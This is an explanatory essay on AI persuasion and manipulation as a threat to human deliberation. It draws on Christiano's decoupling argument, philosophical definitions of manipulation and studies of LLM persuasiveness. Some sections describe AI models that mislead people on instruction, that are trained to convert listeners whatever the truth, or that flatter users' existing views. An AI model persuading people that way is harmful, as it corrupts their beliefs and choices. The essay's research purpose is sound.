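# Persuasion by AI systems as a threat to deliberation: how a listener can tell good-faith reasoning from manipulation

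## The problem: the same conversation can inform or manipulate

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, value or choose by communicating with them. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject. The term covers both fair and unfair means. A chatbot persuades a patient whether it talks her out of a false belief about a vaccine or into one.

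People who want to find something out together have to let each other's words change their minds, which also gives a manipulator a way to influence them. The risk is acceptable as long as people can tell, at least roughly, who is arguing in good faith, meaning who is trying to get the question right and would admit it if the evidence turned against their own side. Manipulation bypasses a listener's judgment instead of informing it, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. AI systems could become so persuasive that listeners can no longer tell good faith from manipulation. Some people would then believe things they should not. Others, knowing that this could happen to them, might stop listening to anyone they did not already trust.

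### Deliberation and competition

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, set out the background to this worry in a 2021 essay, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. Deliberation is thinking and talking, alone or with others, to find out what is true or what one wants. It includes learning about the world, settling disagreements and finding better ways to do both. Competition is trying to gain an advantage over others in influence or resources, including by changing what they believe. His examples range from making money and building infrastructure to political campaigns, advertising and war.

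Christiano thinks competition and deliberation change people in different ways. Under competition, people become whatever wins fights, hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and take up the ideologies that spread best. People who have time to deliberate can become what they want to be, and can wait to hand a decision to an AI until they trust its judgment more than their own. Christiano expects competition to speed up and grow more complicated over the next century as AI systems take over more of it. He fears this will derail deliberation and leave humanity with a future it never chose.

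Christiano uses two characters, Alice and Bob, for the rest of his discussion. They have different views and interests, and they would like to work out what they want without the answer depending on who wins the struggle between them. They could agree to pause the struggle, but a real pause would have to stop both military competition and any economic development that gives one of them a later advantage. Christiano thinks this is too much to count on, so he proposes "decoupling" instead, in which Alice and Bob keep competing but arrange matters so that the result of their deliberation does not depend on who is ahead.

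Without AI, they can only partly do this. They can compete now and think later, or leave the thinking to their descendants. But years of competition change people, so Alice will be a different person by the time she reflects.

AI systems might do better. In Christiano's proposal, Alice and Bob each have an AI compete for them by earning money, fighting if it has to and keeping its owner safe. Such a system is a delegated AI, and the person or group it acts for is its principal. The delegated AIs that matter most for persuasion argue or negotiate for their principals, though Christiano's also run businesses and wars. After a while, Alice's own efforts add so little to what her AI achieves that she loses nothing by leaving the competition to it. She can spend her time deliberating and, once she has a clearer idea of what she wants, tell the AI how to use the influence it has built up.

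All of this depends on intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. Without it, delegation makes things worse, because Alice's best way to keep up with Bob may be to build and empower systems that end up competing with her as well. Society then drifts towards whatever goals the most capable AI systems pursue.

Delegation on a smaller scale has already begun. *AI Mediators* (2025) describes people deploying AI agents to act for them in a wide range of economic settings, including finance, as autonomous systems gradually take over decisions from humans. People may find it hard to avoid using these systems. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a person who declines to use systems that would make her much better at choosing means to her ends may lose faith in her own agency altogether, particularly if she routinely competes with others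 who use them happily.

Christiano acknowledges that separating deliberation from competition has drawbacks. Competition now limits bad reasoning to some degree. If Bob's community reasons so badly that it keeps getting factual questions wrong and makes insane plans for its resources, more accurate rivals will normally outcompete it. With capable AI systems guarding its share, the community could pour vast resources into projects that nobody really likes. Timing is also a problem. If Alice and Bob talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may become vastly more powerful before they have agreed on anything. It would then be too late for a promise to treat each other with respect, which both would have made while neither knew who would win. Christiano has no real answer to this either, but persuasion worries him more.

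### Why talk breaks the separation

Decoupling would be easier if Alice could deliberate in isolation, but Christiano gives several reasons why she shouldn't. She and Bob have conflicting desires that they can only reconcile by talking. Bob knows things she does not and may think in ways that improve on hers. People who take a view seriously tend to find the best arguments for it, so hearing Bob out is part of evaluating his views. Contact with other people also keeps a person sane.

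The same conversation gives Alice and Bob a chance to compete. Each has a motive to filter what they tell the other, make misleading statements, and play on the other's fears and biases.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to settle how much weight the law should give to the suffering of farm animals. Bob wants a particular answer. His AI goes through a thousand studies, selects the twelve that favour his side, all of them accurate, and presents them to Alice in the order most likely to move her. This is filtered evidence, meaning true facts chosen because they favour one side. Now suppose instead that Bob cares only about getting the question right, has read the same thousand studies, and thinks these twelve are the most telling. He might send Alice the same message, word for word, but this time it would tell her what the literature as a whole supports.

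Manipulation also gives Alice and Bob a reason to hurry. Whoever becomes cleverer first, through better AI or changes to their own mind, can manipulate the other. Alice may have wanted to change slowly and adopt new technology only once she understood it. But if she expects Bob to be able to talk her into almost anything within a few years, going slowly becomes dangerous. She may then rely on AI systems that she has no good grounds to trust, which decoupling was meant to prevent. Bob can reason the same way about Alice, so both can end up racing although neither wanted to. In larger communities, people can also exploit a group's norms of discussion, evade their enforcement or fight for more people's attention. This wastes a good deal of effort, and the pressure to race remains.

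Intent alignment does not prevent manipulation. An AI that does what Bob wants will help Alice understand the question if that is his goal, but it will manipulate her if he wants her on his side by whatever means. It is equally aligned in both cases, and making it more reliable makes it better at both. Christiano agrees that intent alignment does not address the problem, and he is not sure that any clean answer exists.

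Having an AI aligned with her is not enough to protect Alice either. Her AI serves her intentions, which Bob is trying to change, and if he succeeds, it will carry out wishes that came from him. One response to Christiano's essay made this point and added that in a strange enough situation, Alice may have no definite intentions for her AI to serve. She would then have to deliberate to find out what she wants, and her deliberation would be exposed to the competition her AI was supposed to keep away from it.

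This kind of harm can happen without a hostile Bob or anyone else who intends it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, had earlier pointed out that an AI helping people discover what they most want might come up with moral or philosophical arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. Beth Barnes raises a similar concern in *Risks from AI persuasion*. She suggests that the bigger dangers may lie in a world that has solved alignment "according to a narrow definition" but lacks the philosophical competence to cope with persuasive machines. She is unsure whether persuasion is a separate threat, an instance of the alignment problem or just one of the ways the world may change over the next decade or two. The label matters because if "alignment" covers only what an AI is trying to do, it excludes protecting people's values against other people's AIs,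 and researchers may come to treat that work as less pressing.

A commenter on Christiano's essay thought the phrase about Alice and Bob talking "as they deliberate" was a slip and that he must have meant "compete". The commenter wrote, "I worry about persuasion becoming so powerful that it blocks deliberation", and asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or his delegated AI, was deliberating in good faith or trying to manipulate her. Small, high-trust communities could still deliberate among themselves, the commenter thought, but mutual mistrust would keep them from communicating their insights to the rest of the world.

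Christiano replied that he had meant what he wrote. Alice and Bob talk while they deliberate, to settle differences or learn from each other, and this talk reintroduces competition even if they have otherwise kept deliberation and competition separate. He added that the line between the two does not seem crisp for groups. His essay mentions some possible remedies, such as deliberating apart for a long time, but he expects the problem to stay messy.

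### What is at stake

In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly. He had in mind people who never "snap out of" a bad idea, and people who let others persuade them of one and then have their AIs lock in that belief or value permanently. His own estimate was "easily" over 50%.

Christiano put the loss at about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people now living could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. He thought the easy losses came mainly from the power to lock in a poor view, and less from ordinary bad reasoning.

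These figures are guesses. Neither man derived his from data or a model, and Christiano said the borders of the concept were fuzzy. Both figures also cover every way deliberation could fail, including honest error, so neither measures the harm that AI persuasion alone would do.

They differ largely because they disagree about whether people recover from a decline in reasoning. Wei Dai suspected that good habits of reasoning spread in the past because competition rewarded them. In his account, the norms of the European Enlightenment spread through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and keep up in living standards. Without that pressure, such norms might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, with nothing to bring them back. He conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but pointed to what he saw around him, including people close to him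 who had become certain that hacked voting machines had decided an American election. Christiano saw little empirical support for permanent and widespread backsliding. He noted that violence and insecure property seem essential to many cases of severe backsliding, and decoupling is supposed to remove both.

Christiano and Wei Dai were closer on how neglected the problem was. Christiano thought the value lost to bad deliberation was comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. Wei Dai thought almost nobody was working on how to define manipulation, or on how to make and enforce agreements against it.

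### The argument in six premises

The commenter's two sentences compress a longer argument. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems can move listeners whether or not the side they argue for is right.
2. The message does not show the listener whether the speaker is informing her or manipulating her.
3. What she can learn about the speaker's motives does not show it either.
4. Nor does inspection of the AI that argues on the speaker's behalf.
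5. No form of exchange, and no adviser of her own, makes up for what she cannot see.
6. So a prudent listener discounts what strangers tell her, and insights stay where trust already exists.

The danger comes from premise 1. If AI systems could persuade people only of what is true, Alice wouldn't need to know what Bob was trying to do. She could accept the stronger case, whoever had paid for it. The premise requires only that a skilled persuader can move a listener substantially toward either truth or falsehood, even if falsehood is harder to argue for.

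Premises 2 to 5 concern where Alice might look for help. She can check Bob's factual claims and look for bad inferences. She may know something about Bob himself, such as what he stands to gain, how far his interests agree with hers, and what he would lose if she caught him deceiving her. If an AI is speaking for him, she might ask to see his instructions to it, or have someone she trusts examine the system, which she could never do with a human advocate's mind. She can also change the setting, perhaps by having a second AI argue the opposite case in front of her or by using one of her own as an adviser. Alice needs only one method that works well enough, so a defender of the argument has to maintain all four premises.

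"Well enough" is a matter of degree. A check that exposes most crude manipulation but misses the subtle kind would still be useful, though how useful would depend on how often Alice met the subtle kind. The same method might also work on a question about drug trials but fail on one about ethics, where she and Bob may not agree on what counts as an error.

Premise 6 moves from what Alice can know to what she will do. Her trust discount is the amount by which she reduces the weight of evidence because she doubts its source. The prudent size of this discount depends on what she would lose by believing a manipulator or ignoring an honest stranger, and it may differ a good deal between questions. Since by hypothesis she cannot tell the two apart, she applies the same discount to the honest Bob who read all thousand studies as to the Bob whose AI picked out twelve.

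## Good faith and manipulation: what the words mean

Bob can send Alice the same twelve studies honestly or dishonestly, so the wording of the message cannot be what separates informing her from manipulating her. It is harder to say what does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation in its own right until recently. They discussed it mostly in connection with consent, especially in medicine, where many hold that a patient's consent is not valid if her doctor manipulated her into giving it.

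Writers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. Everyday examples of manipulation include exaggerating the benefits of a choice, making someone feel guilty, nagging, sulking, and leading someone to doubt their own judgment. A good definition would explain what these varied tactics have in common without also covering influence that nobody objects to.

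### Four accounts of manipulation

On one influential account, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weak points in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Framing effects fit this definition well. Some evidence suggests that patients more often choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and a patient is unlikely to notice that the wording swayed her. The account also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people who argue or threaten do so openly. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, considers this distinction the account's most significant advantage,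 though he rejects the account.

He rejects it because some manipulation is open, and he gives two examples from the literature. In the first, a father who thinks New York is too dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there on holiday. He believes she ought to feel guilty, and it is obvious what he is doing. She cancels the trip. In the second, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk. She relapses and loses the promotion.

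Defenders of the hidden-influence account deny that these are cases of manipulation. They say that a target who knows about the pressure is coerced if she cannot resist it, and acts on a bad reason if she can resist but gives in anyway. This keeps the definition intact, but people commonly call guilt trips manipulative.

Other philosophers think that what a manipulator hides is his intention. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides nothing. With AI systems, it matters whether the intention or the method is hidden. Alice would learn the assistant's purpose from a label saying "this assistant works for Bob", but not how it chose its twelve studies.

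On another account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The ideal example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes the viewer want a drink without any thought. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power. Taken literally, the account covers very little, because even nagging and guilt trips leave the target able to think about what to do. If bypassing reason includes every non-rational influence, the account covers too much. Graphic warnings about smoking would then count as manipulation, as would asking someone to imagine herself in another person's place or wearing a good suit to a job interview.

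Massimo Renzo agrees that manipulation is hostile to reason but not that it must bypass it. He thinks a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. This fits a persuasive chatbot better than the example of subliminal advertising does, since a chatbot that argues gives Alice plenty to reason about. But "what she has reason to do" can mean what makes sense given her own beliefs or what would make sense if she knew all the facts, and whether something counts as manipulation can depend on which is meant.

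In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. On his account, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

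Nagging and emotional blackmail are also problems for this account, because a woman who gives in to a friend's sulking may understand her situation perfectly well. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This definition covers the examples but does not explain why we use one word for both. Noggle has since suggested that both work by causing people to make mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting them to act against their better judgment.

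Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about which standard determines whether a belief or an emotion is faulty. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standard, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls his version influencer-centered. On his view, Bob manipulates Alice if he tries to give her a belief that he thinks is false. Others use an objective standard, so Bob's opinion of the belief makes no difference.

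*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) says that a person manipulates someone if he aims at some effect on her and his choice of means is not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to her. Klenk calls this indifference. He used to call it carelessness, but that word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan carefully. His best example is a system that recommends videos to keep people watching. It may offer someone an extremist video, and whether she has any reason to watch it plays no part in the selection. This can be manipulation even if nobody intended it, because Klenk's account depends on the function of an influence, not on anyone's state of mind.

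Klenk's account also covers a case from Moti Gorin, who argues that people can manipulate with true statements and sound arguments. A politician gives voters rational arguments only because she has worked out that this is the best way to win, and she does not care whether the arguments are true. This isn't manipulation under definitions based on deception or on bypassing reason, but Klenk thinks it is, since she would presumably change tactics if something else worked better.

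A voter who follows the politician's sound argument to a true conclusion has lost nothing so far. But the politician's interests only happen to coincide with the truth, and a voter who has learned to trust her can be misled when the two diverge. Alice runs the same risk with a persuasive AI that has told her nothing false so far.

Klenk's account is so broad that it seems to count the man in the interview suit as a manipulator too, because he chose the suit for its effect and not to reveal reasons to anyone. Klenk accepts that he has to say more about what revealing reasons involves, and that his account might classify too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

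### Definitions for machines

Many definitions of manipulation and deception mention what the speaker believes or intends, and researchers disagree about whether language models believe or intend anything. Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to work around this in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They found that existing notions of manipulation depend on four factors:

- **Incentive:** whether the system gains, by the measure it was built to maximise, from changing the person.
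- **Intent:** whether it behaves as though changing her were part of a plan and not a side effect.
- **Covertness:** whether she is unaware of the influence.
- **Harm:** whether it leaves her worse off.

Their definition uses the first three. A system manipulates someone when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change that person intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" make the definition about behaviour, which researchers can study without deciding whether the system has a mind. The definition doesn't require harm, so a system can manipulate a person for her own good.

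Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "persuasion" for any influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which relies openly on reason, evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits vulnerabilities in how people decide. They define deception as manipulation by means of false beliefs, and call it strategic if the system can produce true statements but produces misleading ones when instructions or rewards favour them. The open guilt trip is a problem for their definition of manipulation too, because it is manipulative but not covert.

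The International AI Safety Report 2026 also separates rational persuasion from manipulation and calls the line between them contentious. Jones and Bergen agree that in many cases there may be no clear line. They give the example of using facts selectively to support a case, which Bob's AI does with its twelve studies. Researchers who count manipulative tactics in transcripts still have to decide where the line is.

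Jones and Bergen also list three ways a language model could come to produce persuasive or deceptive text. It may have learned to do so from examples in its training text, its developers may have rewarded it for persuading people, or it may be following an instruction. Each possibility calls for different evidence, which someone with access to the system could look for without first settling what the model intends.

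### What good faith adds

Avoiding manipulation is not the same as arguing in good faith. A barrister who openly argues her client's case manipulates nobody by most of these definitions. But she is not trying to get the question right, and she will not tell the court if she comes to think the evidence favours the other side. Conversely, the worried father might sincerely want to know how dangerous New York is, and be ready to change his mind, while still using guilt to keep his daughter at home.

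The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related contrast in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). People act communicatively when they try to reach an understanding that each can accept for reasons. They act strategically when each aims at success and tries to steer the others' responses. Strategic action can be open, as in haggling over a price, or concealed, when someone only appears to be seeking an understanding. Habermas called concealed strategic action manipulation when the deception is deliberate.

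In Habermas's account, a person who speaks to reach understanding makes three claims at once: that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms she shares with her listeners, and that she means it. If a listener challenges the truth or rightness of what she says, she can answer with reasons. She cannot establish her sincerity this way, because anyone who doubts it can also doubt her when she says "I really mean it." Habermas concluded that she can show sincerity only through her conduct, by going on to act as someone who meant it would. Sincerity is therefore easier to judge in people the listener has known for years. An AI that argues with her for ten minutes and then ends the session gives her very little conduct to judge.

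In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), the essayist Zack Davis takes bad faith to mean that someone's apparent reasons are not the real ones, as when a soldier waves a flag of surrender and then opens fire. A soldier who attacks in uniform is hostile but acts in good faith, because his enemies can see what he is doing. Davis thinks hidden motives are normal in everyday life, so it makes little sense to presume that everyone is free of them and to treat the exceptions as outcasts. He thinks a listener should expect hidden motives and judge arguments on their merits.

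For some arguments this is the best advice. A mathematical proof is valid or not regardless of its author's motives, and Alice can check it line by line. But Bob's twelve studies may each be sound, and his case may still be weak solely because of the other 988, which he has not shown her. To judge his argument on its merits, she would have to read those herself or trust Bob to have chosen fairly, which makes his motives relevant again.

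Davis is right, though, that a test of pure motives would disqualify nearly everyone. Good faith in the sense used here does not require them. A scientist may crave fame and dislike her rivals and still publish a result that refutes her own theory. She acts in good faith because what she says depends on the evidence.

### Four hard cases

#### Convenient truths

Bob, whose AI picked out twelve studies, is a speaker who tells only convenient truths. Alice reasons about everything he sends her, so he does not literally bypass her reason. Whether he influences her covertly depends on what she knows about the selection. She can allow for it if he says "here is the best evidence for my side". But if he says nothing and she takes the twelve studies as typical, he has hidden the selection, which is what sways her. He has also tricked her in Noggle's sense, because she now has a false belief about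 the literature, even though she read nothing false. By Klenk's definition, he manipulates her if he chose the studies for their effect. If he announced the selection, he might no longer be hiding anything, but he still wouldn't be arguing in good faith, because he isn't trying to get the question right. Economists have studied the separate question of how far filtered evidence should move a listener who suspects the filtering.

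#### The sincere fanatic

Suppose a sincere fanatic is wrong but wants Alice to share his beliefs for her own sake. Judged by his own standard, he isn't manipulating her, because he is trying to give her what he takes to be true beliefs and fitting emotions, but by an objective standard he may be, because the beliefs are false. The objective standard therefore risks counting anyone who argues honestly for a mistaken view as a manipulator. Under Klenk's definition, the fanatic is a manipulator if he will use anything that brings people over to the cause, but not if he sets out his reasons because he wants Alice to see them.

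A fanatic who has lived by his creed for thirty years passes Habermas's test for sincerity, since his conduct shows that he means what he says. But if no evidence would change his mind, he is not arguing in good faith, because he would never report that the evidence had turned against him. A listener can therefore be right about a speaker's sincerity and still trust his testimony too much.

#### An AI trained on conversions

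Suppose the speaker is an AI that has no settled beliefs and was trained to convert as many people as possible. Asking whether it believes what it says won't show whether it is arguing in good faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to classify such a system. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the system does not manipulate anyone, though many people will find both answers unappealing. One could also say that the system manipulates in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

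Klenk's definition applies most easily. The number of conversions explains what the system says, and revealing reasons matters only where it happens to convert people. Carroll and colleagues would also find an incentive to change the listener, but would still have to ask whether the system acts covertly and as if by plan. What the system says could still be true. If its training audience checked claims carefully and accurate arguments won them over, the system could learn to argue accurately. It would then resemble Gorin's politician, who makes good arguments only as long as they work.

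#### An honest AI with a dishonest principal

The last speaker is an honest AI acting for a dishonest principal. Joel Rudinow described a human version in 1978. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and sincerely reports that the man is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit the man at the officer's request. The man has got what he wanted from both of them, even though the officer has manipulated no one.

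Bob can use his AI the way the man used the officer. He gives it a folder containing only the twelve studies and asks it to tell Alice what the research shows. It reports the contents accurately, so it would pass a test of honesty. Or he tells it everything but instructs it to argue for his side without lying. Every sentence it writes is then true, but chosen to suit Bob. In both cases, Alice would be wrong to take the AI's honesty as evidence of Bob's good faith. She needs to know how Bob is using the AI, including what he gave it to read and what he told it to do.

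### Judging influence by its result

All these definitions require someone to know how or why a speaker chose his words. A rival approach looks at what happens to the listeners. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares how people's opinions change when they talk to an AI with how opinions change in a process that most people would accept as fair.

The process they chose is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers draw a random sample of citizens and ask for their views on a list of proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, and question competing experts. Afterwards, they answer the same questions again. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair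 way to discuss them, so nobody has to decide in advance which direction an AI should move opinion.

*DeliberationBench* uses 65 proposals in 12 topics, taken from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in all. Half of the topics concern democratic reform, energy, taxes and benefits, and the rest concern how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model. The others talked to it about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from that of simply using a chatbot. Nobody told the models to persuade. According to the paper's supplement, the only standing instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

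The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. These averages count movement in either direction, including normal variation in survey answers, so they do not measure how far a model can shift opinion in one direction.

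Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for the policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but not among the people who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26). A p-value indicates how surprising a result would be if there were no association, but it is a poor measure of how strong the association is. Noise in both sets of data probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

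The resemblance does not extend to polarisation. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not shrink in the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Opinions also spread out slightly after people talked to an AI, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a fellow citizen from the other party would not do, but their data do not confirm this.

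The six models changed participants' opinions in much the same way, although participants rated them differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 much lower on most measures. How good a conversation felt was apparently a poor guide to how it changed people's views. That is discouraging for Alice if she hopes to notice when an AI is influencing her in a bad way.

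Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is neutral. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from Americans. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their views differently after deliberating. An AI might sometimes do better than a deliberative poll by supplying a relevant fact that the participants never heard, and its benchmark score would fall as a result.

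The comparison has a more serious weakness for Alice's purposes: it ignores how an AI changes people's minds. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, or by presenting only one side. Bob's AI could do well on a question by arguing for a proposal that had gained support in a deliberative poll, however it won people over. The three therefore advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They would treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning and use the benchmark alongside other tests, such as whether a model leaves people with more accurate beliefs.

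Used like that, the benchmark could show that a widely used chatbot was pushing a whole population toward views that fair discussion would not lead it to, which no individual user could detect. Alice can't use it to judge the conversation she is having, because the results are averages over thousands of people on questions that a deliberative poll had already covered. The models were also in their default state and had nobody's case to argue, whereas Bob's AI would be working for Bob.

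### What the speaker would have said

The honest Bob and the partisan Bob differ in how they would have responded to different evidence. If the thousand studies had pointed the other way, the honest Bob would have sent Alice different ones and drawn the opposite conclusion. The partisan Bob would have had his AI find another twelve that supported the same conclusion. The fanatic would have said what he always says. The AI trained on conversions would have changed its message only if the new evidence had also changed what converts people. As a starting point for applying his definition, Klenk proposes a similar test, which compares the method someone used with the one they would have chosen in order to reveal reasons.

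Good faith therefore depends largely on what a speaker would have said if the evidence had been different. A single conversation shows Alice only what Bob says about the evidence as it is. If she asks what he would have said otherwise, she gets another statement from Bob. She could learn more by seeing whether he admits it or explains it away when the evidence goes against him, but she would need to know, without relying on Bob, that the evidence was against him. Even then, a patient manipulator might concede a small point to win her trust on a larger one.

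## How persuasive AI systems are

Bob's good faith matters to Alice only if his AI could change her mind when he is wrong. The argument's first premise is that it could, and researchers can test this fairly directly by giving an AI system a position to defend, letting people talk to it, and comparing what those people think before and after. Early studies mostly found that AI systems persuade people about as well as other people do. Larger experiments since 2025 have found that AI systems are clearly more persuasive, at least in typed conversations.

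### Right answers and wrong ones

Most persuasion experiments use political questions, where nobody can mark one side as correct. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Each of the 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. They earned money for correct answers and could not look anything up. Some worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was secretly told to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

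People who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, with accuracy of 78.0% and 62.4%. The same model left people better or worse informed depending on a single instruction, which supports the first premise.

Claude was more persuasive when it argued for right answers. People working alone got 29.8% of their answers wrong, and Claude's honest help removed about two fifths of those errors. When Claude tried to mislead people, they got wrong only about a fifth of the answers they would have got right alone. But its lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 3.5 percentage points more often than the answer a human promoted when that answer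 was right, and 10.3 points more often when it was wrong.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a similar but weaker result. DeepSeek was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, but it was when arguing for wrong answers (people went along with it 34.7% of the time, against 28.2% for humans). The human figures came from the first study, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human persuader.

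Quiz takers also became warier of Claude as they went on. It started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost roughly a point with each question, though the decline was clear only where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After staying at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no similar drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is only suggestive, but people do seem to have trusted the AI less once they had caught it arguing for a wrong answer, which they could do only on questions where they already knew the right one.

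### A fourteen-minute conversation

People may hold on harder to a political opinion than to an answer to a trivia question, and a stronger human opponent might also close the gap between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested both possibilities in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, filing their analysis plans before collecting any data.

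In the first three experiments, each participant signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She read one of ten statements about British policy and rated her agreement on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then connected her to a persuader without revealing whether it was a person or an AI. The two took turns typing, and neither could paste text, so a human persuader could not paste in an AI's words. The participant could leave after the second turn, and the chat ended after the tenth. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. Afterward, she rated the statement again.

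A control group chats with an AI about a non-political topic. A persuader's effect, in percentage points, is how much further average agreement moves among the people it tries to persuade than in the control group. If average agreement would otherwise have been 40, an effect of 13 points raises it to 53.

The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and their average effect was about 13 points. The table compares this with four groups of people.

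| Human persuaders | Background | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Prolific workers with no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

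The human experts had financial incentives to do well. The best in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. The debaters chose the policy statements themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI's average in those experiments.

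Averages like these can hide large changes in some people. Among participants who opposed the statement at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Support for a candidate seems harder to change than an opinion on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked to the model for about six minutes. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9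 points towards her. That is roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements tested in the two previous elections.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* adds that Harris voters also moved towards Trump after talking to a model that supported him, while a model that agreed with the voter had little effect. Trump and Harris cannot both have been the better choice, so at least one of the models was moving people away from the better choice, even though nobody can mark a vote right or wrong as Liu and colleagues marked a quiz.

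People can also say they have changed their minds without acting any differently. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Claude raised average donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. A pound just received from a researcher is easy to give away, so these results are weak evidence about large gifts.

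### Where the lead comes from

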